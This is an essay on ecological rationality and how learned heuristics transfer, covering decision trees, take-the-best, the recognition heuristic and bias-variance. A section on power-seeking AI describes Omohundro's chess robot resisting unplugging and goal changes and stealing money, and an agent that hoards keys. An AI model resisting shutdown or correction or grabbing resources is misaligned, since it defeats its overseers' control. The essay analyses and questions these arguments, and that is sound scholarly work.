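# Ecological rationality, evolutionary mismatch and the transfer of learned heuristics

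## Learned heuristics and the question of whether they transfer

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses a few pieces of information and ignores the rest. People and animals acquire such rules through evolution and individual learning, and artificial systems acquire them through training. A rule that works well in the environment that shaped it may or may not work well elsewhere. Psychologists who study decision making have examined this problem for decades, as have biologists who study traits that outlast the conditions that produced them. Philosophers writing about artificial intelligence took it up more recently, and they disagree about whether a machine that learned to gather resources and influence during training would continue to do so afterwards.

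Some heuristics need very little information. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a decision tree that the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed to sort heart attack patients into high and low risk. The doctor first checks the patient's systolic blood pressure. If it is below 91, the patient is at high risk and no further checks are needed. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 is at low risk. Older patients are classified by whether they have sinus tachycardia, a type of rapid heartbeat. The tree leaves out most of the measurements that a hospital takes and does not distinguish between a patient of 63 and one of 90, but it still classified patients more accurately than some rather complex statistical methods.

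Blood pressure, age and heartbeat are the tree's cues. A cue is an observable feature that a rule responds to because it used to go with something that mattered. The doctor wants to know whether the patient's life is in danger, but no monitor shows that directly, so the rule uses features that a monitor or a form does show.

### Planning and compiled strategies

Suppose a woman has driven to the same office for six years, turning left at the second roundabout. Her company then moves across town. On the first Monday after the move, she turns left anyway and notices only when she reaches the old car park, even though she knew about the move and had packed some of the boxes.

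If she had planned the drive that morning, she would have got it right, because she had all the knowledge she needed. Planning means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of the alternatives at the time of choice. She instead used a compiled strategy, which is a way of acting that evolution or learning has stored and that cues trigger without its consequences being worked out each time. The term comes from programming, where compiling a program means translating it once, in advance, so that the machine doesn't have to translate it at every run. Her cue was the roundabout at a quarter past eight. For six years that cue had coincided with an office on the left, but on Monday it no longer did.

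People use stored strategies, even though planning gives better answers, because planning takes too much computation. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) describes ideal planning. The agent gives every possible sequence of future sensations a utility, a number for how desirable it is. It estimates how probable each sequence is under each course of action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility weighted by those probabilities. With S possible sensations, A possible actions and N time steps, the straightforward calculation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps. For a toy world with ten sensations, ten actions and ten time steps, that comes to 10^21 steps, so a machine performing a billion steps a second would need about thirty thousand years to choose its first action.

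Todd and Gigerenzer make the same point in psychology. Chess has a best move in every position, but no person or computer can calculate it in a reasonable time. Todd and Gigerenzer also argue that a mind can't solve this problem just by searching until further search is no longer worthwhile. It would have to weigh the likely benefit of each further step against the time and effort involved, which can take more knowledge and computation than the original problem did. A mind therefore has to rely partly on rules it already has.

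Most real agents combine compiled behavior with planning. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a gradual handover from natural selection to planning. Selection first produced fixed behaviors, such as growing toward light. Later it produced drives such as hunger, and animals worked out for themselves how to satisfy them. Humans have a compiled hunger drive, for example, but no evolved routine for taking a slice of Swiss cheese out of a fridge, so they have to plan how to get it. When surroundings change, plans can adjust within minutes but compiled drives stay the same, so an agent may put a lot of planning into satisfying a drive that no longer serves its original function.

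### Executing adaptations and maximizing fitness

Biologists have disagreed over their own version of this distinction. Many who study behavior treat organisms as maximizers of inclusive fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes through one's own offspring or those of relatives. On that view, an animal should behave in ways that serve its fitness in its current conditions. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) reject this view in *The Past Explains the Present*. An organism receives its genes at conception, and the selection that assembled those genes happened earlier, without information about future conditions. If behavior still suits the present, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the respects that the adaptation depends on.

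Their main example concerns incest. Inbreeding is bad for offspring, partly because it pairs up harmful recessive genes, but people can't perceive genetic relatedness directly. Among our foraging ancestors, children who spent their first years in close contact were usually kin. The evolved mechanism, named after the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck, appears to use this early contact as a cue for kinship and to reduce later sexual interest. In the Israeli kibbutzim, which were communal settlements, boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy. They had little sexual interest in one another, even though they were unrelated.

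Someone who assumes that people maximize fitness would have to look for a hidden advantage in avoiding one's nursery companions as mates. Perhaps strangers make better mates because they are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides object that a researcher who is free to add assumptions can always find some such advantage. Their own explanation does not depend on whether the avoidance helps or hurts in a kibbutz. Critics replied that nobody can observe the ancestral past, so stories about it are also easy to invent. Tooby and Cosmides answered that this difficulty does not justify substituting the present for the past. That seems logically right, but any particular story about ancestral life remains as uncertain as the evidence for it.

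In later work, Tooby and Cosmides described individuals as "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers." *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), brought the phrase to readers interested in artificial minds, with the human taste for sugar as its main biological example. Yudkowsky also compares an adaptation to a toaster, which was designed to make toast but does not contain its designer's intelligence and will not reshape itself when someone tries to cram in a whole loaf. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes Tooby and Cosmides's explanation that natural selection cannot inspect one organism in one situation and fit its behavior to that situation.

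A chess program only executes instructions, yet it searches for winning moves because those instructions include predicting and comparing outcomes. It also matters which outcomes are compared, since a person can plan skillfully for a mate or a meal without ever considering the spread of their genes. Tooby and Cosmides add that planning relies on evolved ways of sorting new situations into familiar kinds, so even a planner still partly depends on the evolutionary past.

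A strategy's native environment is the range of situations in which selection or training shaped it, together with how often each occurred. Tooby and Cosmides, who use the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness," define it as a statistical composite of the conditions that ancestors met, weighted by how often they met them and how much those conditions affected fitness. They insist that it is not a place, habitat or period. Each adaptation has its own, so the composite for the human eye differs from the one for language. The native environment of the commuter's habit is some fifteen hundred weekday mornings.

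The definition includes frequencies because a change in them can make an environment new to a strategy even when all its elements are familiar. Unrelated children presumably played together in the ancestral past too, but the kibbutz changed the proportion, so that most of a young child's constant companions were not kin. Tooby and Cosmides call such a change an environmental "mutation" and hold that a single one can disrupt behavior in many areas of life.

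A strategy transfers when it continues to succeed in an environment other than its native one. Human eyesight works well enough in offices and cinemas, but the Westermarck mechanism did not transfer to the kibbutz nursery. A strategy that fails to transfer may never be triggered, as when the commuter moves to a city with nothing like the old roundabout. A compiled strategy may also misfire, which means it is triggered in a situation where it does not do what it was selected to do. If the commuter stays but her office moves, she still encounters the cue and turns the wrong way.

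### Power and instrumental convergence

In the debate about AI, the stored strategies at issue are those for getting and keeping power. Power here means the ability to bring about many different outcomes through resources, influence or open options. Examples include money, allies, spare computing time and a decision that one has not yet had to make. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports that theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues similarly treat power roughly as the ability to reach valuable states in the future.

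Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as resources and survival, help with most final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in 2012. He argued that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had already argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives," meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

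*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the argument with a chess robot, though little of the reasoning is specific to chess. The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both, by theft if nothing in its goal counts against theft. It also gains by making its search more efficient and by redesigning itself. It would even resist having checkers added to its goals, because playing checkers would leave less time for chess.

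Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims. The first is that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, and the second is that agents will in fact pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first without something to connect them. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other things matter too, such as fairness and the welfare of other people.

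The chess robot connects money to chess by planning. It predicts how the money would help its chess and acts on that prediction. The word "drive" can mislead, because nothing in the robot resembles hunger. The robot decides to stay plugged in by calculation, and it would have to redo the calculation whenever the question came up.

A system with limited computation has good reason not to calculate the value of power afresh for each decision. The benefits of power usually lie far ahead, since money or computing time gained today remains useful over many later moves. In Omohundro's formula, the number of time steps is in the exponent, so the computation needed for planning grows exponentially as the system looks further ahead. But if instrumental convergence is true, the answer hardly varies, because more resources are better than fewer for most goals and in most situations. It is therefore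 natural to store the answer instead of recalculating it. An insect that darts away from a shadow protects itself in this way, without estimating what it would lose by dying. Omohundro expects stimulus-and-response designs to be the most rational for systems with very little computation, with deliberation appearing only as computation grows. He also expects that approximate systems, once they are powerful enough, will still show all the troublesome drives.

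A system could learn a heuristic without anyone intending it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe how this might happen in model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions tend to bring high reward in which states. The reward changes the system's internal settings but need not become something the system aims at. Suppose that in training, claiming spare computing time often came before a high score. Training would then strengthen the tendency to claim it in similar states, and the system would never have to represent why doing so was useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung caution that "model-free" describes how training adjusts a system and leaves open how the system then picks its actions, so a network trained this way may still come to plan internally.

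### Two opposed conclusions

If an AI system's power-seeking is a habit of this kind, there is arguably less to fear from it. According to the narrowness objection, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung set out in order to answer, AI systems run by learned heuristics will seek power only in situations like those of training. On this view, a system's behavior comes from many competing heuristics, each active only in its own context. A system that learned to claim spare computing time during programming tasks would do so only during programming tasks. It would have no general aim of gaining power that could carry over to banks or governments, as the chess robot's calculation would.

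The opposite conclusion is that such habits will misfire outside training in ways nobody can predict. Thorstad, who doubts that such cases show any danger of catastrophe, describes an experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in a simple game. The agent came to pursue the keys for their own sake, and in environments with plenty of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys are a resource useful only for opening chests, but the agent kept gathering them when this no longer served that purpose. In a system with thousands of such habits, no one would know exactly which features of training each habit responds to, or where those features will next appear in a different context. On this view, one could expect the system to grab and hoard resources in some odd situations, but could not predict which ones.

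Both conclusions assume that compiled strategies work only where they were formed, but they differ on where the cues appear. The narrowness objection assumes that the cues appear only in the training situations, so the habit is not triggered elsewhere, as with the commuter's left turn in a strange city. The prediction of misfiring assumes that the cues also appear in new situations, without the conditions that once made them useful, as at the roundabout after the office had moved. Neither argument allows for a habit that is triggered in unfamiliar surroundings and still succeeds there, as a rule for keeping resources in reserve would if it worked almost everywhere.

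## Ecological rationality: what it means for a rule to fit its environment

Whether a rule keeps working in new surroundings depends on what made it work in the old ones. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of how limited minds reach reasonable decisions, attributed that success to both what a mind can compute and the structure of its environment, which he compared to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Gigerenzer and Todd (2008), in *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, point out that nobody could work out how scissors cut by studying only one blade.

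For example, Todd and Gigerenzer report in *Environments That Make Us Smart* that only 28% of Americans become potential organ donors, compared with 99.9% of the French. Most people in both countries seem to follow the same rule, which is to stick with the default if there is one. In most American states people have to opt in to become donors, while in France they are donors unless they opt out. A researcher who studied only minds might test people's personalities and moral attitudes, and would miss this difference in defaults.

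### A relation between a rule and an environment

Ecological rationality is the degree to which a strategy succeeds because it fits the structure of a given environment. That structure includes how reliably each cue points to the right answer, how much the cues overlap, and how often each kind of case comes up. Whether a rule is ecologically rational therefore depends on the environment in which it is used. Bullock and Todd, in *Made to Measure*, compare a rule to a tin-opener, which suits tins but not oil drums. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, likewise hold that heuristics are neither rational nor irrational in themselves.

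An older standard, which psychologists call coherence, requires only that a person's judgments be consistent with one another. For example, the coherence criterion of transitivity requires anyone who judges A larger than B, and B larger than C, to judge A larger than C as well. Researchers who study ecological rationality instead compare judgments with the world. They assess how accurate the judgments are, how quickly people reach them and how much information people need to do so.

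A person can meet either standard without meeting the other. Someone who always judged the alphabetically earlier of two cities to be larger would make perfectly transitive judgments, but would probably do no better than a coin toss. By contrast, someone using a rule called Minimalist looks up cues in random order and decides on the first one that separates the options. Suppose city A has only a top soccer team, B only a university and C only an exhibition site. This person might judge A larger than B because the soccer cue came up first, B larger than C because the university cue did, and C larger than A because the exhibition cue did. These judgments can't all be true, but Todd and Gigerenzer report that the rule is still fairly accurate in some environments.

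Defenders of coherence reply that inconsistent people can lose money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with. Bullock and Todd answer that inconsistency does harm only if someone in the environment offers such swaps and the losses outweigh what the inconsistent rule gains elsewhere. If both are true, the rule fails by the ecological standard, so there is no need to appeal to coherence. This answer seems right in a familiar and stable environment. It is less reassuring if the environment may change, because someone could then begin to exploit the inconsistency.

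### Take-the-best and tallying

Take-the-best is a rule for deciding which of two options has more of something, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It consists of a search rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule:

1. Look up cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it favors one option.
2. Stop at the first cue that one option has and the other lacks.
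3. Choose the option that has it.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, apply take-the-best to German cities. One cue is whether a city was once an exposition site (validity 0.91), and another is whether it has a soccer team in the major league (validity 0.87). If only one of the two cities was an exposition site, a person using the rule chooses that city without checking the soccer cue. If both were, or neither was, the person checks the soccer cue next.

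The obvious alternative is to use all the cues. Each cue gets a weight, and an option's score is the sum of the weights of the cues it has. Take-the-best ignores most of this information, but under one condition it always agrees with the weighted sum. Each weight must be larger than all the later weights put together:

w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ, w₂ > w₃ + … + wₙ, and so on down the list.

To see why, suppose two options first differ on the second cue. The option that has this cue gains w₂. The other option can gain at most w₃ + … + wₙ from the remaining cues, which is less than w₂, so its total stays lower. The same argument applies whichever cue first separates the options, provided take-the-best checks the cues in order of weight.

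Suppose there are four cues, and the option with the higher weighted sum is the larger city. Option A has only the first cue, and option B has the other three. Take-the-best stops at the first cue and chooses A. This is right if the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, because A scores 8 and B scores 7. It is wrong if the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2, because A scores 4 and B scores 8.

Tallying, another simple rule, counts cues and ignores their weights. A person using it chooses the option with more cues in its favor, and guesses if the counts are equal. In this example, they would choose B, by three cues to one.

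| Cue weights | Score of A | Score of B | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 7 | A (right) | B (wrong) |
| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 8 | A (wrong) | B (right) |

The weight condition guarantees agreement on every possible pair, but a rule can do well without meeting it. Whether a rule fits depends on how often each kind of pair comes up as well as on the weights. Four yes-or-no cues allow sixteen different profiles, which form 120 pairs. With weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2, take-the-best chooses the lower-scoring option in only 9 of these pairs. Tallying never prefers the lower-scoring option, but in 22 pairs the counts are equal although the scores differ, so a person using it would have to guess and would make about 11 errors. If all the pairs were equally common, take-the-best would do slightly better even though its condition fails, but if most pairs looked like A and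 B, tallying would do much better.

In Todd and Gigerenzer's looser description, take-the-best does well where some cues are much more valid than others and the cues overlap a good deal, because later cues then add little to the first, while tallying suits environments where the cues are about equally valid and overlap little. People seem to respond to such differences. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants tended to use whichever was more accurate in their environment, take-the-best or a weighted sum. How people recognize which kind of environment they are in is still an open question.

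### The recognition heuristic

The recognition heuristic needs even less information. If a person recognizes one of two options and not the other, they choose the one they recognize. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants, about two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. The sample was tiny, but Goldstein and Gigerenzer also worked out mathematically when such a result should occur.

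Suppose that a test covers all the pairs that can be formed from N cities, and that a person recognizes n of them. Recognition validity, α, is the share of pairs in which the recognized city is the larger, counting only pairs with one recognized and one unrecognized city. Knowledge validity, β, is the share of correct answers when the person recognizes both cities. If the person recognizes neither, they guess and are right half the time. The expected share of correct answers is then

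f(n) = 2 · (n/N) · (N − n)/(N − 1) · α + (N − n)/N · (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) · ½ + (n/N) · (n − 1)/(N − 1) · β

Each term multiplies the proportion of pairs of one type by the person's accuracy on that type. Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate the formula with three Parisian sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has heard of none of them, guesses every time and scores 50%. The eldest has heard of them all and has a knowledge validity of 0.6, so she scores 60%. The middle sister recognizes half the cities, with a recognition validity of 0.8 and the same knowledge validity as the eldest. About 50.5% of her pairs contain exactly one city that she recognizes, 24.7% contain none and 24.7% contain two. Her expected score is 0.505 × 0.8 + 0.247 × 0.5 + 0.247 × 0.6, or nearly 68%, which is higher than the eldest's score even though she recognizes fewer cities.

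This happens whenever recognition validity exceeds knowledge validity, as long as both stay constant as the person learns more names. Suppose the eldest sister forgets one city completely. In the 99 pairs that include it, she can now use recognition and be right 80% of the time instead of 60%. Nothing changes in the other pairs, so her score goes up. In real learning the validities shift, so Goldstein and Gigerenzer also ran a simulation in which a program learned the names of 83 German cities, starting with the best known. It still did best with partial knowledge. When the program also had data on exposition sites and soccer teams, it answered fewer questions correctly with all 83 cities than with 23.

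In their first experiment with people, Goldstein and Gigerenzer showed 22 Chicago students pairs of large German cities and asked which was larger. When the students recognized only one city of a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average. This does not show that they used the rule, because they might have known other things that favored the city they recognized. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore taught another 21 students that cities with major-league soccer teams are usually larger, and which of several well-known cities had no team. In the 296 pairs where this information counted against the recognized city, the students still chose that city 273 times.

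The evidence that ignorance can improve accuracy is weaker. Another 52 Chicago students scored 71.1% on American cities and 71.4% on German ones, a gap of 0.3 points that hardly shows less knowledge is better. The more striking result is that the students did no better on their own country, especially since anyone who knew the five largest American cities in order and guessed the rest would have scored 71%.

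Recognition misleads when people know a name for reasons unrelated to what they are judging. Goldstein and Gigerenzer created this situation in the laboratory by showing sixteen Munich residents the same American city names repeatedly over four weekly sessions. Some of the names had been new to them, and seeing them in a laboratory told them nothing about the cities' size. In the first week, given a city they knew and one they didn't, they chose the unfamiliar one 9.6% of the time. By the fourth week they chose it 17.2% of the time, and their accuracy on repeated questions had fallen from 74.8% to 71.3%. The fall was small and, with so few people, only just reached statistical significance on a one-tailed test. But given a name from earlier sessions and a new one, they chose the name they had seen before 74.3% of the time.

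Advertisers can produce the same effect deliberately. Shoppers who choose the brand they recognize do well if good products become better known. Gigerenzer and Todd note that a firm can exploit this by spending money on making its name familiar instead of on improving its product.

However, people don't follow recognition blindly. Todd and Gigerenzer observe that few rely on it for a place like Chernobyl, which they know they have heard of for reasons other than its size. This is hard to reconcile with the soccer experiment, where students ignored evidence against the city they recognized. Perhaps the difference is that the soccer information concerned the city's size, whereas the nuclear accident explains why people would recognize Chernobyl whatever its size.

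### When some cases are more common or matter more

So far, each pair of cities has counted equally, but real decisions differ in how often they arise and how much depends on them. Bullock and Todd give the example of students who ask a professor which of two job offers to accept. One professor judges 80% of all possible pairs of universities correctly, and a colleague judges 70% correctly. The students may still do better with the colleague if the first professor's mistakes involve the offers students get most often, or the ones that matter most.

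Bullock and Todd used simulations with the 83 German cities and nine cues to test the effect of frequency. They compared take-the-best, Minimalist, a form of tallying, and multiple regression, which calculates the best weights for all the cues. In some versions, the most common pair of cities came up ten or a hundred times as often as the rarest. All four methods did better when large cities, or cities of very different sizes, came up more often. They did worse when small cities, or cities of similar size, came up more often, even though Bullock and Todd had adjusted each method to each version.

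One reason for this is that a yes-or-no cue can only divide cities into two groups, so it can't separate many pairs of neighbors in a ranking. Another is that the cues came from almanacs, which mostly record facts that are true of some large cities and hardly any small ones. These cues suited the questions people usually ask about cities, and worked less well when the simulation used different ones.

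The importance of each decision had a larger effect in a simulation of foraging. Bullock and Todd used a database of 8,124 mushrooms, about half of them poisonous, each described by 20 yes-or-no cues. A simulated forager checked cues one at a time until one of them led it to eat or reject the mushroom. There were four environments:

- In one, the forager scored a point for every correct decision, whether it ate an edible mushroom or rejected a poisonous one.
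- In another, it gained points for eating edible mushrooms, lost points for eating poisonous ones and got almost nothing for rejecting any.
- A third was similar, but the size of the gains and losses depended on the mushroom's smell.
- In the last, eating a single poisonous mushroom killed the forager and reduced its score to zero.

For each environment, Bullock and Todd started with 20 populations of 1,000 random rules. They copied the better-scoring rules into the next generation with occasional random changes, and repeated this for 5,000 generations. This left 93 different rules that did very well where they had evolved, only two of which appeared in more than one environment.

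A rule can also succeed outside the environment that shaped it if its errors there do little harm. Rules from the environments without lethal mushrooms did about equally well when the forager scored a point per correct decision, because they could tell roughly the same number of mushrooms apart. They did much worse when a single poisonous meal was fatal, because they tolerated an occasional one in exchange for more edible mushrooms.

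Bullock and Todd also tried a rule similar to take-the-best, which ordered the cues by how accurate each was across all the mushrooms. It did adequately when every correct decision counted the same, and very badly in the other three environments. Where poison was lethal, no single cue could safely identify an edible mushroom, so the rule rejected any mushroom that lacked even one cue. Every mushroom lacked at least one, so the forager ate nothing. The evolved rules first rejected groups that were mostly poisonous. Another cue could then safely identify edible mushrooms among those that remained, although it was unsafe across all the mushrooms. Foragers using these rules wrongly rejected about one edible mushroom in ten and ate no poisonous ones.

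### Where an environment begins and ends

All these results depend on what counts as the environment, which leads to a criticism. A researcher defending a rule can define the environment narrowly enough to include only cases where the rule works, while an opponent can define it widely enough to include many failures. If there is no principled way to choose between definitions, any rule can be made to look ecologically rational, and the claim that a rule succeeds where it fits its environment is circular.

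The choice of boundary affects the results. Goldstein and Gigerenzer took the answers of students who had compared up to 30 German cities and rescored them as if the test had covered only the 29 largest, then the 28 largest, and so on down to two. The students' accuracy rose and fell irregularly as the list got shorter, although their answers stayed the same. The formula for recognition correctly predicted the direction of 26 of the 28 changes in accuracy.

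Replying to a critical review by David Over, Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000) argue in *Ecological rationality and its contents* that a rule fits a pattern of information rather than a topic. Take-the-best suits any choice in which the importance of the cues falls off steeply, whatever the options are, and researchers can specify that condition exactly. It is not an adaptation for comparing German cities, which did not exist when human minds evolved.

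This also affects the narrowness objection about power-seeking AI systems, because a new situation can resemble training situations in topic or in structure. Banking and programming have little in common as topics, but a rule learned in one could still fit the other if the cues were related to success in the same way. For the rule to be triggered, the system would also have to detect those cues in their new form.

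A description of an environment's structure helps only if researchers can establish that structure without checking whether the rule succeeds. Goldstein and Gigerenzer did this for recognition by counting how many articles in the *Chicago Tribune* mentioned each German city with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with the city's population and 0.79 with the number of Chicago residents who recognized its name. Recognition and population correlated 0.60. A similar study of American cities, using the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and students in Salzburg, gave slightly higher figures.

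If newspaper coverage had been unrelated to population, it would have been hard to explain why recognition worked, however well the students had done. The counts of newspaper mentions also help explain particular mistakes. Essen and Dortmund are large cities that the American newspaper rarely mentioned, and few people in Chicago recognized them.

An environment that no longer exists is much harder to measure. Bullock and Todd accept that inferring past environments from present behavior and then using those environments to explain the behavior is circular. They argue that the circularity is harmless because each round produces new, testable predictions. This is true only if a failed prediction can count against the proposed environment, because researchers who simply revise the environment after every failure learn nothing about the past.

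Researchers also can't use measurement to decide which cases to measure. Bullock and Todd recommend a representative sample of the cases that the decision maker meets, taking into account how often each occurs and how much depends on it. The boundary then depends on the decision maker's circumstances instead of the researcher's preferences. This works reasonably well for students choosing between job offers, but it is harder to apply to someone about to enter an unfamiliar environment, because there is no record yet of what they will meet there.

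Even for familiar environments, researchers have limited tools for describing structure. Todd and Gigerenzer call the existing vocabulary "woefully incomplete and incohesive." Hertwig and colleagues want researchers to also explain what produces the structures they describe. The newspaper study is a modest step in that direction. If people recognize large cities because newspapers write about them, recognition should become a worse guide to size when newspapers start choosing stories for reasons other than size.

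## What happens to simple rules when the environment changes

Researchers usually test a rule on new cases, which may come from the environment that shaped the rule or from one that has changed since. Suppose a hospital builds a decision tree from half of its heart patients' records and checks it against the other half. Both groups came to the same hospital in the same years, so low blood pressure indicates the same risk in both, apart from chance differences. If doctors still use the tree thirty years later, on patients with different diets and drugs, low blood pressure may indicate a different risk. Much of the evidence that simple rules are robust comes from splitting one set of records in this way, so it doesn't show how well the rules would work after such changes.

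### Why simple rules often predict new cases well

A rule that takes its settings from data can go wrong on a new case for three reasons, which statisticians add up as follows:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the rule's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions would vary from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict.

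Suppose a bakery sells 10 rye loaves a day on average, with a day-to-day variance of 16. One baker always expects to sell 8. This guess has a bias of 2 and no variance, because it doesn't depend on data, so its expected squared error is 4 + 0 + 16 = 20. Another baker expects the average of two earlier days' sales. That estimate has no bias, but its variance is 16/2 = 8, so its expected squared error is 0 + 8 + 16 = 24, which is higher than the fixed guess's. If the second baker averages sixteen days instead, the variance falls to 1 and the error to 17, which is lower than the fixed guess's.

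The sum does not hold exactly for choices that are simply right or wrong, but scarce data cause the same problem there. *Cognitive success* (Schurz, 2014) compares take-the-best, which decides on the most valid cue that separates two options, with regression, which calculates the best weights for all the cues. If regression can learn from every pair in the population, no other weighted sum of cues does better. In practice it learns from a sample, perhaps a fifth of the pairs, and overfits, meaning that it fits its weights partly to accidents of that sample. Take-the-best overfits less because it has to learn only the order of the cues.

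Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) ran the best-known comparison of this kind in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* They collected 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. They fitted each rule to one half of each data set and then tested it on the other half. On the first half, regression chose correctly 77% of the time, take-the-best 75% and tallying, which only counts cues, 73%. On the other half, take-the-best scored 71%, tallying 69% and regression 68%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per choice, while the other two used every available cue, an average of 7.7.

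The heuristics' lead over ordinary regression is small, and regression is a weak benchmark when data are scarce. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues point out in *The roots of rationality* that heuristics can approximate Bayesian inference that starts from extreme assumptions. Tallying, for example, suits someone who assumes that all cues are about equally valid. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) used this idea in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* to build a continuous range of models, with the heuristics at one end and ordinary regression at the other. Models in between predicted best in all their simulations. Giving doubtful information less weight therefore seems better than ignoring it, at least for anyone able to do the computation.

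It is also hard to predict where take-the-best will win. Overlap among the cues usually favors it, but Schurz reports that he and Paul Thorn constructed environments where weighted sums win despite the overlap, and others where take-the-best wins without it.

Investment provides a more extreme case, because one popular rule uses no data. The equal-split rule is to divide money evenly among the available assets. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 models that use past returns to calculate a better split. None of the models was consistently better across seven data sets. They also estimated that the standard model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat the equal split for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50 assets.

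Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington (2010) replied with *In Defense of Optimization*. They blamed the poor results on estimating expected returns from short, recent stretches of data, which can yield absurd forecasts. Their optimized portfolios usually beat the equal split when they used longer records, or even rough but plausible assumptions about returns. This reply limits the claim, but variance is still a problem, since longer records and plausible assumptions are both ways to reduce it.

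### What these contests leave open

In the comparison across 20 data sets, the cases were split into halves at random, so any difference in a cue's validity between the halves was due to sampling. The estimate of 250 years comes from simulated returns whose underlying distribution never changes. Both results are about how hard it is to learn a fixed environment from little data.

A change in the environment adds bias, and it can add it to any rule. Suppose the bakers keep their old methods while average sales of rye bread rise to 14 a day, or fall to 6. Their expected squared errors are then as follows:

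| Baker's forecast | Average stays at 10 | Average rises to 14 | Average falls to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 20 | 52 | 20 |
| Average of 2 old days | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| Average of 16 old days | 17 | 33 | 33 |

The fixed guess does worst after a rise and best after a fall. It is equally simple in both cases, so simplicity can't explain the difference. Its accuracy depends on whether the change happens to move the true value toward the guess or away from it.

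Take-the-best has its own weakness because it bases each decision on one cue. Suppose three cues each favor one option in every pair, and their errors are independent. The best cue is right 90% of the time and the others 70%. Take-the-best scores 90%, and a majority vote among the cues, also a simple rule, scores 86.8%. If the environment changes so that the best cue is right only half the time, take-the-best drops to 50% but the majority vote only to 70%.

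A change in the environment can also reduce the number of cases in which a rule applies. Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, divide a method's success into its validity where it applies and the range of conditions in which it applies. For example, if someone comes to recognize every city on a list, the recognition heuristic can no longer be used to choose between them, even though its validity hasn't changed.

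### When base rates and cues change at different speeds

Some changes do favor simple rules. Gigerenzer gives the example of a parent who must decide whether a child should play by the river or in the forest. Nobody has seen a crocodile in the river for years, but one attacked somebody there yesterday. Most parents would ignore the good long-term record and choose the forest. In many experiments, psychologists have treated similar behavior as an error called base-rate neglect. People often give too little weight to how often an event happens overall (its base rate) compared with the evidence about the particular case.

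Suppose it rains on 70% of days, and a barometer gives the right forecast on 60% of both wet and dry days. In 100 days, it will point to dry weather on 28 of the 70 wet days and 18 of the 30 dry ones, so someone who trusts it alone will be wrong on most of the days when it does. If the season then changes and it rains on only 30% of days, the barometer will point to dry weather on 12 of the 30 wet days and 42 of the 70 dry ones. Trusting it alone now gives the better forecast on those days, while someone who still combines it with the old figure of 70% will go on expecting rain.

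Todd and Goodie, in *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*, simulated many changes of this kind. In each simulated lifetime, an organism made 10,000 predictions about which of two events would follow a cue. The base rate and the cue's accuracy each jumped to a new random value at its own fixed interval, from every 10 events to every 5,000. Six possible intervals for each gave 36 environments, and they ran 50 lifetimes in each environment.

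They compared five strategies. The first was Bayesian and combined base rates with cue accuracy, estimating both from a memory in which old events gradually faded. The second used only the cue's accuracy, the third shifted that accuracy five percentage points toward the base rate, the fourth used only the base rate, and the fifth was a simple neural network. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. "Much steadier" means one quantity went at least ten times as long between changes as the other.

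| Strategy | All environments | Cue accuracy much steadier | Base rate much steadier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| Cue only | 66 | 72 | 59 |
| Cue with small adjustment | 69 | 73 | 66 |
| Base rate only | 66 | 59 | 72 |
| Neural network | 68 | 65 | 70 |

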